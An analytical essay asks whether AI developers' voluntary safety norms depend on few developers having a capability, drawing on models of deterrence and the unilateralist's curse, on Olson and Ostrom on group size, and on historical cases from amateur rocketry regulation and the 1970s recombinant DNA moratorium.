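# Do AI developers' safety norms depend on few developers having the capability?

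## Why the number of capable actors might matter

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work partly under rules they wrote for themselves. Since 2019, several have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to hold some models back, or to release them in stages. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires. A voluntary commitment becomes a norm once a community expects its members to keep it and enforces it mainly by its own means, such as damaging the reputation of members who break it or excluding them from the group.

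Few companies made the early promises, because few could build the models that the promises covered. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time, needs money, chips and staff that most companies lack. But other companies usually gain the same capability later, as costs fall, employees change jobs and rivals work out the method. Some developers also publish their models' parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training). Anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.

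Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors by any of these routes, and a capability is scarce when few actors have it. One capability can stop being scarce while newer ones still are, so a count of capable actors only makes sense for a single capability at a single date.

If AI developers' safety norms depend on few developers having a capability, each norm lasts about as long as it takes others to catch up. If the norms depend on something else, such as law or insurance, people could put that in place before a capability spreads. Amateur rocketeers, genetic engineers and researchers who find software flaws faced versions of this problem earlier, and their histories offer some evidence.

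### Compliance, coverage and effect

"The norm held" can refer to compliance (whether the actors that the norm binds obey it), coverage (the share of capable actors it binds), or effect (how much harm it prevents).

Suppose that five companies can build a model that would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and that all five promise to withhold it. A year later another 45 companies can build one, and none of them has promised anything. The first five all keep their word, but the promise now covers 10% of the companies that can build such a model, down from 100%. If one of the 45 publishes its model, the promise may have almost no effect. Someone who studied only the original five would still conclude that the norm had held, because all five complied.

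A norm that everyone follows can also have little effect because it regulates the wrong thing. The legal scholar Bloche (2003) pointed out in *Rogue Science* that the norms scientists have imposed on themselves concern method, namely accurate reporting, testable theories and repeatable experiments. They don't restrict what people may do with the knowledge. A virologist could follow all of these norms and still publish a result that helps someone make a weapon.

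Diffusion lowers coverage by simple arithmetic unless the newcomers sign up. Whether it also lowers compliance depends on incentives.

### Four ways in which numbers could weaken a norm

Breaches may become harder to see. On the simplest account of deterrence, a holder of a capability complies when

gain from a breach < probability of detection × penalty

If a developer would gain 10 from breaking a rule and the penalty would be a loss of 100, it complies as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. Five companies whose engineers know one another may well detect breaches that often. Among several hundred, the chance might fall to 5%, and the same developer would break the rule even though its character had not changed. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, a review of research on shared natural resources, held that people who can identify one another are more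 likely than strangers to develop norms of restraint. They added that tracking devices, the internet and the news media now let large groups watch each other too, so detection need not fall as numbers rise.

The penalty for breaking a norm may also shrink as the number of capable actors grows. Exclusion hurts only while the group controls something that its members cannot get elsewhere, such as jobs, shared data or a place to publish. Once enough capable people work outside the group, an expelled member can join them. Some newcomers also have no standing to lose. An anonymous uploader, for example, faces no reputational penalty, however likely detection is.

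Even if every holder stays as careful as before, more holders means more chances for one of them to fail. Suppose that each of n holders has a 2% chance per year of a harmful release, through accident, theft or choice. Each gets through the year safely with probability 0.98. If their failures are independent, all of them do so with probability 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of at least one harmful release is

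1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 9.6% for 5 holders and 64% for 50. Years count the same way as holders do. Five holders over ten years run the same 64% risk as fifty holders over one year, so on this model scarcity buys time and nothing more.

Last, restraint achieves less when others will not restrain themselves. Imagine a company that has discovered a dangerous technique and is deciding whether to keep it secret. Each of n rivals has discovered it too and will release it with probability 20%. Withholding works only if every rival also withholds, which happens with probability

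0.8ⁿ

or 80% against one rival and 11% against ten. Say the company puts the value of preventing the harm at 100 and loses 20 by staying silent. It should withhold as long as 100 × 0.8ⁿ is greater than 20, which is true up to seven rivals and false from the eighth. Its conscience has not changed at all. AI companies reason in a similar way when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over a stated baseline such as what rivals' models already make possible.

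| n | Chance of at least one harmful release in a year, n holders | Chance that withholding works, n rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | about 0.001% |

The withholding formula covers only harms that a single release is enough to cause in full, such as the harm from publishing a recipe. A laboratory that prevents a leak from its own building still prevents the harm from that leak, however many other laboratories are leaking. As more developers gain the capability, norms of secrecy should therefore weaken much more than norms of safe handling.

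Both formulas also make the strong assumption that failures are independent. Developers copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and read the same warnings, so their failures probably cluster. If fifty holders always fail together, the chance of at least one release in a year is 2%, the same as for a single holder, but all fifty releases happen at once. If no two holders ever fail in the same year, their individual chances add up to 100%. The 64% figure therefore falls within a range from 2% to 100%. For five holders, the range is only 2% to 10%. Clustering does not change the average number of releases, which for fifty holders is one a year.

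The effect of withholding also depends on whether developers' choices are linked. If rivals all make the same choice, withholding works 80% of the time, however many rivals there are. The formula understates the effect of withholding if one company's decision to withhold encourages others to do the same, and overstates it if that decision leaves a gap in the market that others are tempted to fill.

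Who acquires a capability can matter more than the number of holders. If five careful holders each have a 2% yearly chance of a harmful release, the total yearly risk is 9.6%. Adding a sixth holder with a 30% chance raises it to 37%, about the same as the risk from 23 careful holders.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of capable actors might matter even if none of them is reckless or selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed groups in which every member wants only the common good and any one member can act alone. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the design, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy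 did more harm than disclosure would.

In the model, an initiative has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of n agents sees V plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, then for a harmful initiative each agent wrongly sees a benefit with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

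Suppose an initiative has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will wrongly judge the initiative worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though no agent is biased, because the initiative goes ahead if even the most optimistic agent alone favors it, and the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value by more as the number of agents grows.

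Bostrom and colleagues proposed that agents in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. Agents could pool their information, defer to a vote or an existing law, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an agent should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 if there are two agents, and 1 if there are four. As an example of deference, Bostrom and colleagues cited the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety.

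These remedies get harder to apply as the number of capable actors grows. A vote requires the actors to know who the others are. The higher threshold requires them to estimate how many there are, and it is optimal only if they all apply it. National law moves the problem from individual actors to countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to permit it.

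People dispute how much weight the curse deserves. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that past progress often came from mavericks whom their principle would have stopped, and they discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They replied that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that some excess of unilateral action did good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, takes the concession as evidence against the whole argument. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of all collective action, when agents who know their own fallibility act more cautiously. This objection seems mathematically right, but it is less reassuring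 for a capability that anyone can download, because some of those who download it will never have thought about the problem.

The curse also assumes that errors are independent. Holders who all rely on the same evaluation of a model tend to be wrong together, so adding more of them changes little.

### Olson and Ostrom on group size

Economists and political scientists have argued for sixty years about how a group's size affects its members' self-restraint, mostly with farmers, fishers and labour unions in mind. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) claimed that rational members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from his own effort, any few members are less likely to gain enough to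 justify doing the work for everyone, and organising the group takes more resources.

Olson distinguished groups less by their size than by whether one member's conduct makes a noticeable difference to any other member. In a group of a few firms it does, so each firm has some reason to cooperate for fear that the others will stop, though he thought the outcome was indeterminate. In a large group it does not, and Olson denied that unselfishness would help. He compared an unselfish member to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, who looks like a crank even to the people he wants to save. Social pressure also fails in a large group, because members cannot all know one another and have little reason to snub someone whose defection has no noticeable effect. The withholding formula describes much the same problem.

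Olson was even more pessimistic about groups of competitors. When firms restrict output to raise prices, a firm that refuses to join gains more than those that take part, at their expense. Such schemes usually need nearly every firm to take part, which gives each one a reason to hold out for better terms. AI developers that withhold a profitable model are in a similar position, because their customers can go to a developer that releases one. So even on Olson's account, having few developers would make restraint possible without making it likely.

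The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought this too pessimistic. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) draws on evidence from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems with between 50 and 15,000 users. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers draw lots for fishing spots and then rotate through them. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot arrives early in the morning and finds anyone who has taken it. Cheating is easy to detect because the person it hurts is there to see it, and this works about as well for many boats as for few.

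Comparisons across sites gave mixed results on the effect of group size. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a later review by Ostrom (2002), cited a study of 37 irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users and another of Nepalese systems with up to 475. Neither found a relationship between the number of users and performance. In a study of forests, the smallest groups were worse at monitoring than middle-sized ones, presumably because they had too few people to guard the forest. Ostrom suggested that the relationship between group size and success is curved.

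Her laboratory experiments are more telling because they varied the rules while keeping the number of people fixed at eight. Each person divided tokens between a shared resource, which the group could overuse, and a private activity with a fixed return. Groups with 25 tokens per person who could not talk earned 21% of the best possible net yield. One conversation raised this to 55% and repeated conversations to 73%, although nobody enforced what people agreed. Groups that could fine one another but not talk earned 37%, or 9% after subtracting the cost of the fines. Groups that talked and then voted to adopt fines earned 93%, or 90% after that cost.

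The power of the tools also mattered. When participants had 10 tokens each instead of 25, groups that could talk repeatedly reached 99% of the maximum possible return. Ostrom compared the groups with 10 tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and the groups with 25 to farmers with chainsaws. Agreements helped both, but the groups with 25 tokens had more to gain by cheating and cheated more often. A stronger capability may make a norm harder to maintain even if nobody new acquires it.

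These findings may not fully apply to dangerous technology, because Ostrom deliberately left out situations in which users can do major harm to outsiders. The fishers she studied restrained themselves to protect their own catch, whereas AI safety norms mostly protect people who are not AI developers. The lasting institutions she described also tend to have clear boundaries, so members know who has a right to the resource and can act against anyone who doesn't, but an open-weight model has no such boundary. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, observed that local institutions which had worked for centuries in stable communities often fail when change is rapid. Ostrom and colleagues also described established users who abandon their restraint, or even join the race to use up a resource, when newcomers arrive who do not share their rules.

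### The rival hypothesis

Olson's view is closer to Ostrom's than it seems, because he accepted that coercion could hold a large group together. He thought compulsory membership was by far the main reason that large national labour unions survived. This suggests an alternative to the view that norms need there to be few capable actors, which is that a norm lasts as long as it has outside support and the number of actors matters much less.

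One support for a norm is a chokepoint, a supplier, funder, insurer or venue that most users of a skill must go through and that can therefore enforce a rule. Ten thousand hobbyists who buy from one supplier are easier to police than twenty who make everything at home. Law adds penalties that do not depend on reputation. An insurer can charge careless members more or refuse to cover them. Visible harm also helps, because an explosion reveals a breach at once and reminds everyone why the rule exists, while a leaked file may do neither. Each of these makes detection more likely or the penalty larger, and can do so even when many people have the skill.

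The most informative communities are those with many holders and strong supports, or with few holders and no supports. Both views predict the same result when few holders have strong supports or many holders have none, so those cases are little help in deciding which view is right. If a norm survives among thousands of people who depend on one insurer or one funder, scarcity was not necessary, and if a norm collapses among four or five companies with no outside constraints, scarcity was not sufficient. The best evidence comes from a single community in which only one factor changed, and where the dates show whether breaches followed the arrival of new holders or the loss of a support.

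The effect of the number of capable actors can be hard to separate from the effect of a norm's supports, because diffusion often destroys supports. For example, a supplier loses control when a second supplier opens or when people can copy the product for free. In that case, the support disappears as the number of holders rises, and the useful test is whether a new support restores the norm while that number stays high. Diffusion can also create supports, as when a skill spreads, somebody gets hurt in an accident, and a legislature responds.

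The answer may also differ between the three measures. For example, a funder's conditions could keep compliance near perfect among those it funds while coverage shrinks every year. The reasons actors give for breaking a norm are also evidence, though weaker. A company that drops a safeguard and points to its rivals may be giving its real reason or making an excuse. Whether the company kept its other promises when no rival was close can help distinguish the two.

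## Amateur rocketry since 1957

Amateur rocket builders in the United States adopted their safety norm after the skill of building rockets had begun to spread. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many American teenagers began building rockets at home and mixing their own propellant. No small group had ever controlled the skill, so its scarcity cannot explain why the norm took hold.

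### Home-made propellant and the factory motor

Some of the home-made rockets exploded. Time's *Hobbies*, an article about the eighth national meet of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR), reported the association's estimate that eight years earlier, home-made rockets had been killing or maiming one in seven of the amateurs who tried to mix fuel and fly them. The Museum of Flight's archive guide, *Series I. Model Rocketry, 1957-2008*, dates the first of these yearly meets to 1959, so the article dates from 1966 and the injuries from about 1958.

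The estimate deserves little trust. *Time* gave no method for it, and it's hard to see how anyone could have counted the teenagers mixing propellant in garages. NAR also promoted the alternative to home-made motors, so it had a reason to exaggerate their danger. The same article mentioned dozens of people blinded or burned by one common type of mixture. Even if all home-made rockets together had hurt 300 people, a rate of one in seven would mean that only 2,100 had tried, which seems low for a national hobby. But people were seriously injured, and Stine (1958), in *Be Smart! Be Safe!*, told young readers of a modelling magazine that some of them had already lost a hand.

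G. Harry Stine had worked on flight safety at White Sands, a military rocket range in New Mexico. According to the Museum of Flight's biographical note *Harry Stine*, he published an article on rocket safety in 1957, and the inventor Orville Carlisle wrote to him about a small model rocket that Carlisle had designed. They started Model Missiles, Inc., the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors. Vern Estes then built a machine that mass-produced the motors. Stine also founded NAR in 1957.

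Model rocket fliers buy factory-made motors ready to use, so they never handle loose propellant. By 1966 a motor cost as little as 25 cents. The National Association of Rocketry also specified paper and wood for the rocket itself, so that an exploding motor would throw out "nothing but confetti", as its executive director told Time.

The written code changed as factory-made motors became available. Stine's 1958 version, for a forerunner of NAR called the Model Missile Association, contained fifteen promises. It banned explosive warheads, firing at targets and the most dangerous chemicals, and it required electrical ignition from a distance. It still let people make their own motors, provided they had studied the subject and worked under a knowledgeable adult. By 1966 NAR's code called for factory-made motors instead. The rule became strict once these motors were cheap enough that a teenager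 could fly a rocket for a quarter and gained little by breaking it. Stine had also helped found a company that sold the safer product, so the rule served his commercial interest as well as safety.

*Rockets, Radio and RNA*, a comparison of technical hobbies, describes how the US Army tried to help amateurs mix propellant more carefully. Bertrand Brinley, who led the Army's amateur program, wrote a manual for them in 1960, and the Army's artillery school also issued a guide. The National Association of Rocketry, by contrast, came to define its activity as "sport rocketry," which excluded home-made motors.

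### What holds the code up

Anyone can assemble a rocket, but most hobbyists depend on a manufacturer for the motor. Time magazine reported five manufacturers in 1966. This reliance on a few suppliers made the motor a chokepoint, and the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) built much of its system around it.

A motor has to pass test firings before it goes on sale. The National Association of Rocketry's *Laws & Regulations*, a guide for members, explains that in most of the country only NAR and the other national organisation, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, can certify motors. California's fire marshal runs a separate program. NAR's *Safety Information* adds that the association retests motors periodically, and that every kit and motor sold in the United States comes with a copy of its safety code. So even children who have never heard of NAR receive its rules and probably fly motors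 that NAR or Tripoli has tested.

Fliers also need a field, and schools, park departments and farmers usually want liability insurance before they allow a launch. NAR supplies $5 million of cover, which it extends to the landowner, but the insurance does not pay if the flier broke the code or used an uncertified motor. Tripoli's code also ties insurance to compliance (Tripoli Rocketry Association, October 2024). Insurers of nuclear plants have set similar conditions. One careless member can make a whole rocket club lose its field, so the other members have a reason to stop him.

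The law also applies some of the same rules to people who never join NAR or Tripoli. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, writes model codes that most American fire marshals rely on. NFPA 1122 covers model rockets, and NFPA 1127 covers the larger high-power rockets. NAR and Tripoli help write both codes, and Stine sat on the responsible committee for twenty years. NAR lists 46 states where both codes apply statewide, unless a more specific law overrides them, because those states adopted a general fire code that includes them. In those states, breaking the hobby's main safety rules is generally also illegal. The other four states, Arizona, California, New York and Oregon, have their own rules or leave more to local officials.

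High-power fliers must also be certified. Under NFPA 1127, only a certified adult may buy or possess a motor above class G, or one with an average thrust above 80 newtons. Hobbyists grade motors by letter, and each letter covers up to twice the total impulse of the one before. NAR and Tripoli are the country's only certifying bodies, and each recognises the other's certificates. Exclusion is therefore a serious penalty for a high-power flier, because someone whom both organisations reject has no lawful way to buy the motors in most states.

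Breaches are also easy to see at organised launches. An inspector checks each high-power rocket before it flies, and a range safety officer can refuse to let any of them fly. Under Tripoli's code, nobody else on the field can overrule that officer on safety.

### Accidents, and the people outside the clubs

The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and its clubs compiled almost all the available figures. Two sets of NAR training slides, *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013) and *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017), contain the best of them. The total number of flights comes from *Sport Rocketry*, an NAR handout from about 2014.

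| Event | Number | Flights | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed flights in NAR's safety review | 523 | 6,169 | Reviewed in 2005 |
| Flights that NOVAAR, one NAR club, recorded as unsafe | 374 | 5,092 | 2007–2009 |
| Motor malfunctions at that club | 54 | 5,092 | 2007–2009 |
| Deaths from electrocution while retrieving rockets | 5 | About 180 million, at 12 million a year | 15 years to 2017 |
| Deaths from a rocket striking someone | 1 | More than 500 million | 1957 to 2017 |

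In the 2005 review, rockets failed on about one flight in twelve. NAR checked that rate against two other sets of records, of 4,546 and 9,622 flights. About three quarters of the failures involved the recovery system, such as a parachute not opening. These failures seldom injure anyone, presumably because the code keeps people well back and the rockets are light. The norm prevents harm mostly by limiting the effects of failures.

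The club's rate of motor malfunctions, about 1% of flights, can't be compared directly with the old estimate of one in seven. That estimate counted injured people, each of whom may have fired many rockets, while the club counted flights with a motor malfunction.

The handout stated that no sport rocket flight had ever caused a death. This was true only because NAR counted only deaths caused by the flight itself. Its slides from 2013 listed five people who had died over the previous ten years trying to get rockets down from power lines. In November 2015, a rocket whose parachute had not deployed struck a Scout leader in the face at an event in California and killed him. A hobby blog post, *Mike Bentley* (2015), described this as the first recorded death from a model rocket in 58 years.

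The flight totals are also uncertain. Nobody counts launches in parks, so the figure of 500 million probably comes from motor sales. NAR's web page *Rocket Safety* still gave that figure in January 2026, although at 12 million flights a year the total should by then have passed 600 million. Even if NAR overstated the number of flights tenfold, there would have been only one death from a falling rocket in 50 million flights. Serious injuries are harder to judge because NAR gives no total for them.

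As far as NAR knows, none of the six deaths happened at its own launches or Tripoli's. In a statement on the death in California, the National Association of Rocketry (2015) said that, to its knowledge, no member of either organisation had taken part. NAR couldn't establish whether the fliers had followed the code. An obvious objection to the whole record is that the code covers only people who join. Judged by membership alone, the objection is right, because outsiders must account for most flights. A brief of a 2002 court ruling, *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc., Inc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco*, put the two organisations' membership at about 9,000, and each member would have had to launch more than 1,300 rockets a year to account for all 12 million annual flights.

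But the low number of deaths is more informative because most fliers had no standing in NAR to lose and no range officer watching them. The most likely explanation is that they bought the same tested motors as everybody else. The National Association of Rocketry's *Trained Safety Officer Program*, a training manual, also names manufactured motors as a major factor in the hobby's safety. The deaths that did occur fit this explanation, because a safe motor doesn't keep a person away from a power line or make a crowd watch the sky. The parts of the safety code that cover those risks depend on somebody being there to enforce them.

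NAR's definition of sport rocketry excludes people who still mix propellant alone, so its figures include none of their injuries. The factory motor gave most people a better option than mixing propellant, but it could not stop the rest from doing so.

### Larger rockets and the return of home-made motors

Tripoli began as a local science club in Pennsylvania in the 1960s. It became a national organisation in the mid-1980s, as more hobbyists took up rockets larger than NAR's model code allowed. These larger rockets can do much more damage. NAR's slides from 2013 gave the energy of a .357 Magnum bullet as about 750 joules and the energy of a rocket that had pierced a car as about 7,700 joules. Another rocket, which fell back towards the launch area without a parachute, had more than 15,000 joules.

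Such rockets put bystanders at greater risk, and the hobby's organisations responded with stricter rules. The organisations certify users and set safe distances that rise with the power of the motor, up to 2,000 feet for the largest high-power rockets with several motors. Fliers also need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration to use the airspace. Even with these conditions, the activity is not confined to a handful of experts. *Yeah, so rockets* (Wasson, 2026) describes an annual launch in Kansas that draws people from other countries. The local club regularly gets permission for flights there as high as 50,000 feet.

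By 2017 the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) had recorded several recent injuries from high-power rockets and was warning that rockets hit vehicles and buildings too often. It published no separate count of high-power flights, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for them. This gap is serious because the very large overall flight totals come mostly from small model rockets.

Home-made propellant also came back. The Tripoli Rocketry Association lets members who have reached its second certification level fly motors they made themselves, which it calls research motors. It restricts them to listed types of propellant and does not allow anyone to fly a research motor that has been sold for profit. In January 2023 Tripoli ended the separation between research launches and commercial-motor launches, so one code now covers both. The National Association of Rocketry still permits only certified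 commercial motors, under both its *Model Rocket Safety Code* and its high-power code.

As the skill matured, one organisation kept the original prohibition, and the other replaced it with a qualification and a supervised place to fly. Some hobbyists now develop propellant publicly. Cockfield (2026), in *Photographing Rocket Chute Deployment At 10 Km*, reported on Joe Barnard, who runs a one-man rocketry company, BPS.space, and is designing his own propellant in an attempt to reach space. It is no longer true that hobbyists don't mix propellant, but it would be hard to call this a collapse of the norm, since the rule existed to prevent injuries among people who didn't know what they were doing.

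### The lawsuit over propellant

While NAR and Tripoli were helping to write the fire codes, they were also fighting the agency now called the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) over federal explosives rules. Many larger motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, which the federal government had put on its first list of explosives in 1971. For years the government left toy rockets alone, but in April 1994 ATF told a manufacturer that only motors with 62.5 grams of propellant or less were exempt. Above that limit, users faced federal controls on buying and storing the propellant.

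The two organisations sued ATF in February 2000, according to the Federal Register (2006). The parties disagreed over whether the propellant "functions by explosion", as the statute requires. ATF conceded that the propellant does not generally detonate, but argued that it deflagrates, meaning it burns much faster than ordinary fire but more slowly than a detonation. A district court accepted this argument in March 2004. It rejected a separate ATF decision about exemptions because the agency had not first sought public comment.

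In February 2006 an appeals court sent the classification back to ATF. Judge Edwards (2006) wrote in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* that ATF had never explained how fast "much faster" was. ATF's own source associated deflagration with speeds of metres per second, while the highest burn rate in the record for this propellant was about a tenth of a metre per second. The court decided only that ATF had given no coherent reason for calling the propellant an explosive, and left open whether it was one.

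ATF reaffirmed its classification that October. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled it on 16 March 2009 in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009), because the agency had dismissed contrary evidence without explanation. He added that cancelling it would pose no serious threat to public health or safety. ATF let the appeal deadline pass in May, as the two organisations told members in their *Joint Statement on the BATFE Litigation* (2009). In July ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that nobody needed a federal licence or permit for the propellant. Some igniters and black powder stayed under federal control. In January 2010 *Dick Stafford's Rocket Dungeon Blog* noted the next explosives list, which omitted the propellant.

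The 2009 ruling ended the federal permit requirement but left the norm's other supports in place. If the permits had been preventing many high-power accidents, accidents should have risen afterwards. NAR's slides from 2017 mention injuries but no deaths from high-power rockets, which suggests that no disaster followed. But without yearly counts of flights and injuries, we can't rule out a moderate rise. Sellers also still had to check a buyer's certification under NFPA 1127, so the case shows at most that the federal permits duplicated a safeguard the hobby already had. It is little evidence of what would happen if the certification requirement were also removed.

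### Was there a norm against guidance?

Fins keep an ordinary model rocket pointing forwards. A rocket with active control measures its tilt and corrects it in flight, which makes it more like a guided missile. In 1958 Stine joked that a reader would have to be "an unknown genius" to fit a guidance system into a model. His code banned firing at targets but did not mention guidance.

Cheap electronics expanded what amateurs could do. Barnard said in Vice's *Meet the Amateur Rocketeer Building Self-Landing Replicas of SpaceX Rockets* that perhaps five independent projects in the previous ten years had tried to steer a hobby rocket by tilting its thrust, generally without much success. Barnard, who has a degree in audio engineering, made it work with the help of textbooks and online tutorials. He now sells flight computers to help fund BPS.space.

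Hobbyists disagree about whether their safety codes allow guided rockets. A participant in *Active Flight Control*, a long discussion on a hobby website, listed the readings that well-informed people kept putting forward. The strictest is that the codes forbid all guidance. Another is that a rocket may steer itself upright but not towards a point in the sky. Others are that the codes forbid only aiming at a target, or that they allow steering once the parachute is out. The argument apparently recurred about every six months, and members had already built rockets that steered by the sun or held themselves vertical. The written rule against targets was firm, but the unease about guidance was unwritten and many fliers did not share it.

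One participant, who seems to have helped write Tripoli's rules, did not want to draw a sharper line. He advised people not to build anything that looked like a weapon and might provoke federal agencies into regulating the hobby out of existence. He was also wary of making control technology too easy for people outside the community to get. But he doubted a rule would help, because "rules only limit the actions of people who care about following rules."

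The unease about using active control has mostly faded. Under Tripoli's 2024 code, an active stability system can justify flying a rocket with a lower thrust-to-weight ratio than the code normally requires. Reluctance to share the technology has lasted longer, at least in places. The builder described in *T-Zero Systems' Teensy-Equipped Model Falcon 9 Boasts Genuine Thrust Vector Control Stabilization* offered tips but refused to release his source code. He may have had legal reasons. In *export control stuff*, Maier quoted a 2014 note to the US list of controlled weapons technology that exempts hobby rockets only if they contain no active controls.

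No organisation seems to have punished anyone for sharing a control system, and it's hard to see how one could have. The Rocketry Forum threatens permanent bans for discussing flights that violate the safety codes, but the codes contain no rule about sharing. There is also no part whose supply can be restricted as motors can, since the hardware is ordinary electronics and the rest is software and knowledge. The evidence is thin, consisting of an undated argument and one builder's decision, but it fits the expectation that secrecy is harder to maintain than safe handling once a skill spreads.

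Amateur rocketry's rules against deliberate harm were also never tested much. DiEuliis and Emanuel noted that the early objections to the hobby concerned accidents, not security. In the 1950s the person most likely to lose a hand was the one mixing the propellant, so Stine could tell readers that the code was there to save their lives. Someone who wanted to hurt other people would have had little use for a model rocket. A participant in the guidance discussion made a similar point about the newer technology, saying that arms makers have better places to look and that a smuggler would do better with a large drone. The hobby's good record with millions of fliers is strong evidence that people can keep handling a technology carefully as it spreads, when a safe product is cheap and careless people are likely to hurt themselves. It is much weaker evidence about a skill that people could profit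 from misusing, or whose victims would mostly be strangers.

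## Recombinant DNA research, 1973 to 1982

In July 1974, eleven biologists at American institutions asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments with DNA, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. Within two years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, had responded to their concerns with detailed rules. The episode is now a standard example of experts restraining themselves. Unlike the early rocketeers, the biologists worried mainly about the public, because one accident might infect people who had never been near a laboratory.

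### An experiment that became easy

Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. An enzyme can cut a plasmid open, and the same kind of enzyme can cut up DNA from another species, such as a frog. When a researcher mixes the two, some plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these plasmids back into bacteria, which copy them every time they divide. The NIH official Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own. Biologists wanted the technique because it gave them many copies of a single gene to study, and because a bacterium with the right gene might make a useful protein such as insulin.

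Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in some animals, to bacterial DNA. He would then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, an instructor, telephoned Berg to object. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI safety, quotes Berg recalling that he was "quite annoyed" and argued back. But he asked colleagues, and several shared Pollack's worry. David Baltimore, a virologist, told him the probability of harm was small but nobody could show it was zero. Berg's laboratory made a hybrid molecule in 1972 but never put it into bacteria.

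Few laboratories could then have repeated the work, which needed many purified enzymes and a lot of skill. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did it with a single cutting enzyme. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg said that their method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and when he asked about their plans, he often found that they had not thought about the risks.

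So this norm, like the rocketeers', began as a response to the spread of a capability. Sheldon Krimsky, whose *Genetic Alchemy* is a social history of the controversy, wrote that the technique started to trouble leading scientists when people without exceptional skill could use it, ending what he called a virtual monopoly. Many of the newcomers really were careless. They had trained as biochemists, and they sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured live cultures down the sink. Snobbery probably played some part too, as Berg complained that his colleagues readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

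### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Boyer described the new method at a scientific meeting in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It asked scientists to put off experiments that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, give them genes for toxins, or introduce genes from cancer viruses. It asked only for care with a less clearly defined set of experiments. Baltimore later explained that this distinction was partly tactical, because the committee expected people to accept the obvious cases "without a lot of deep thinking" and to resist a broader ban.

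Grace concluded that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Her evidence comes mainly from Berg, Baltimore and Maxine Singer, who all helped to organise it and had reason to remember it favourably. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, also reported no known violation. This is a weaker claim than universal observance, because nobody enforced the moratorium. Still, an academic probably had little to gain from a secret breach. Scientists earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to the whole field. A company that could profit from a secret process, or a government making weapons, could benefit from a breach without revealing it.

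About 150 people from some 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether the moratorium should end. The organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, but for three days they saw no sign of agreement even on laboratory accidents. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without rules.

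On the last evening several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that researchers and their universities could be liable if an experiment harmed someone, and that federal workplace inspectors might arrive unannounced. Berg believed this session changed the outcome. The organisers worked through the night on a statement that would let most research resume under precautions. They planned to issue it in their own name because they expected to lose a vote. When Sydney Brenner demanded a vote anyway, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement.

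Cohen was one of them, and he thought others had been afraid to say what they believed. If he was right, some of the consensus came from social pressure among people who knew one another. That would help explain why the norm took hold in a small field, but it would also make the vote poor evidence of what the scientists thought about the risk.

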